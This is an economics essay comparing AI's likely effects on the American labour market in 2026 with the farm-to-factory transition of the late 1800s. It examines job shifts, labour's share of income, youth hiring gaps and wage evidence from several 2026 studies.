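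In *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. They expect growth in healthcare, construction and management, and decline in office support, retail and transport. About 11 million workers (range 6 to 16 million) might have to change occupation.

Those changes could be harder than leaving a farm for a factory was. Roughly 85 per cent of the growing jobs require a certificate or other credential, and only about one in seven of the workers who have to move could do so with little or no retraining. A farmhand in the 1880s needed no certificate to work in a mill, and the division of labour was making many factory jobs easier to learn.

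The scale is also larger. Eleven million jobs in ten years is 7 per cent of the total if there are about 150 million jobs, as in Baker's example. Farming's share of the labour force fell more slowly, by 12 percentage points between 1870 and 1900, or about 4 points a decade.

### The supply of workers

Farming's share of the labour force fell while the number of farm workers was still growing, so few people had to leave farming. The American labour force grew by 2.7 per cent a year between 1870 and 1900, and other industries took more of the newcomers, so an occupation's share of employment could fall without its workers losing their jobs.

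Workforce growth now does much less to ease shifts between occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) shows hours worked in non-farm business growing by only 0.4 per cent a year between the end of 2019 and the third quarter of 2026. If office work declines, more of the adjustment will have to come from office workers changing careers.

A slowly growing workforce should normally be good for pay. Immigration probably held wages down somewhat before 1900, but employers may now face a shortage of workers. KRDO's *As college graduates fret over finding jobs, a record shortage of workers* (2026) reports on projections of the largest labour shortage yet. If AI can fill the vacancies, however, the shortage will not give workers much bargaining power, and the supply of AI can grow far faster than immigration ever did.

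### Labour's share at the start

Headlines about the labour share can make 2026 look better or worse than 1900, depending on who counts as a worker. The table compares two current measures with their closest equivalents in Budd's estimates for 1900.

| | 1900 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay only | 45.4% of private income | 49.6% of gross domestic income |
| Including the work of the self-employed | 60.1% of private income | 52.7% of non-farm business output |

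The 49.6 per cent figure comes from Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), which notes that 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which employees receive less than half of national income. Employees received a smaller share in 1900, but only because many more people worked for themselves. The second row, which is the fairer comparison, shows that the share has fallen by more than seven points.

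Even that difference may be partly an illusion. Business output includes the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, which most estimates of national income leave out. If Budd's income figures left it out too, the modern share needs adjusting. Supposing that an eighth of output goes on replacement,

52.7 ÷ 0.875 = 60.2 per cent,

which is almost the same as in 1900. The true cost of replacement could be higher or lower, so one cannot say with confidence that labour enters the age of AI with a smaller share than it had then. Its share is clearly lower than it was in the decades after the Second World War.

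Most of that fall came before AI could have caused it. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that recent productivity gains came mainly from a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and capital spending. He expects AI to favour large firms at first, as he says railways did in the late nineteenth century. But big firms can grow rich without labour as a whole losing its share. Railways helped create great fortunes, yet labour's share of income probably rose in the 1880s, one of the busiest decades of railway building.

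The latest fall in the labour share also looks steeper than it was. Indeed Hiring Lab put the share at 54.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, and the official figure for the second quarter was 52.8 per cent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that labour costs per unit of output rose by about 0.2 per cent in that quarter. For the labour share to drop that far, the price of output would have had to rise by about 2.7 per cent in three months, an annual rate of 11 per cent. Most of the drop more likely came from revisions to the data.

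### What has happened to jobs

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen use data up to June 2026 to compare employment in occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in highly exposed occupations was about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. The gap had been 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses.

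The 19 per cent figure is the gap in young workers' employment between exposed occupations and the others, not the share who lost their jobs. Suppose both groups of occupations start with 100 young workers, and the exposed group falls to 90 while the other grows to 111. The exposed group is then 19 per cent behind, although it has lost only 10 workers. The gap appears to come mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs.

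Several details suggest that AI is contributing to the declines. They are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly assists workers. The gap remains when technology firms are excluded, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. Young workers did worst in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which AI reproduces well, while experienced workers gained in jobs that rely on skills learned through practice. In nineteenth-century factories, by contrast, experienced craftsmen were often the ones whose skills lost value.

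Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it appeared before AI was in wide use, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Their estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring have also become more sensitive to the method. One such estimate, a relative decline of 16 per cent, was the main result in the 2025 version of the paper.

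Unemployment among recent graduates gives less reason for alarm. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the monthly survey behind the official American unemployment rate to study June through August 2026. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one makes the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

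Both findings could be true. A graduate who cannot get a programming job may work in a shop instead, and would then be counted as employed, but not as a programmer. The damage would show up later, in lower pay and less experience.

Canadian data point the other way even on hiring. Statistics Canada examined labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026 and found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) gives the rates for workers aged 15 to 29, in the six months before November 2022 and the six months before August 2026:

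| | 2022 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs with little exposure to AI | 4.0% | 3.3% | −18% |
| Jobs more vulnerable to AI | 3.2% | 3.0% | −6% |

If AI were the main reason for weak youth hiring, we would expect hiring to fall more in the vulnerable jobs than in others. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, warned that tariffs and large swings in immigration make AI's effect hard to isolate. The study also covers a wider age group than the American one, so the hiring of teenagers by shops and restaurants could hide a problem among new graduates. Hiring in programming-heavy jobs did fall, from 2.5 to 1.9 per cent, but Mehdi noted that firms may have hired too many programmers during the pandemic.

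The largest estimate of missing jobs comes from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which extended the 2005 to 2019 trend in white-collar employment and compared it with the actual number of jobs. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report a shortfall of 1.5 million, with about 31.9 million jobs instead of the 33.4 million implied by the trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

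Less than half of the shortfall is therefore a fall in employment since 2023. The rest depends on the trend, so a different starting year could make it larger or smaller. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 per cent below its average for 2021 to 2026, while the share barely changed in the economy as a whole. This fits the payroll evidence on young workers better than it fits a general collapse of office work.

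Demand for office workers may also be recovering. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that finance and professional services led a rise in vacancies in October 2026, when the national vacancy rate reached 4.6 per cent, up from a low of 4.0 per cent in December 2025. But hiring held steady.

### What has happened to pay

Most of this research concerns employment, although the nineteenth-century comparison is mainly about wages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had so far adjusted mainly through employment rather than base pay. Edlich and Slok (2026) found the reverse in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study for the asset manager Apollo. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and measured exposure by how people actually use Anthropic's Claude models. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7 per cent lower in highly exposed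 occupations than in others, with no detectable change in employment.

Edlich and Slok seem to mean that pay itself was 6.7 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, which is a serious loss. They put it at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, which is 6.7 per cent of a salary of about $72,000. If the figure instead described wage growth, the effect would be much smaller, because growth of 2 per cent a year would fall only to about 1.9 per cent.

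Some of their results are hard to believe. They estimate an effect of 24.3 per cent for service workers and none for top earners, although AI is best known for doing professional work. The pandemic disrupted low-paid jobs in the middle of the period, which could distort the comparison. But a change in the mix of workers probably doesn't explain the results. If a firm stops hiring beginners on $50,000 and keeps experienced staff on $90,000, average pay in the occupation rises, which would hide a fall in wages rather than create one.

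National figures show productivity growing quickly and pay growing slowly, but they don't show why. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in non-farm business rose by 2.4 per cent and real hourly pay by 0.7 per cent. Among corporations outside finance, output per hour rose by 5.0 per cent and profit per unit of output by 18.7 per cent. In manufacturing, by contrast, real hourly pay rose by 1.7 per cent and output per hour fell by 0.1 per cent.

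A year of slow pay growth is a poor guide to the next thirty years. Real wages in eastern factories fell in 1877, four years into a depression, but grew quickly over the following decade.
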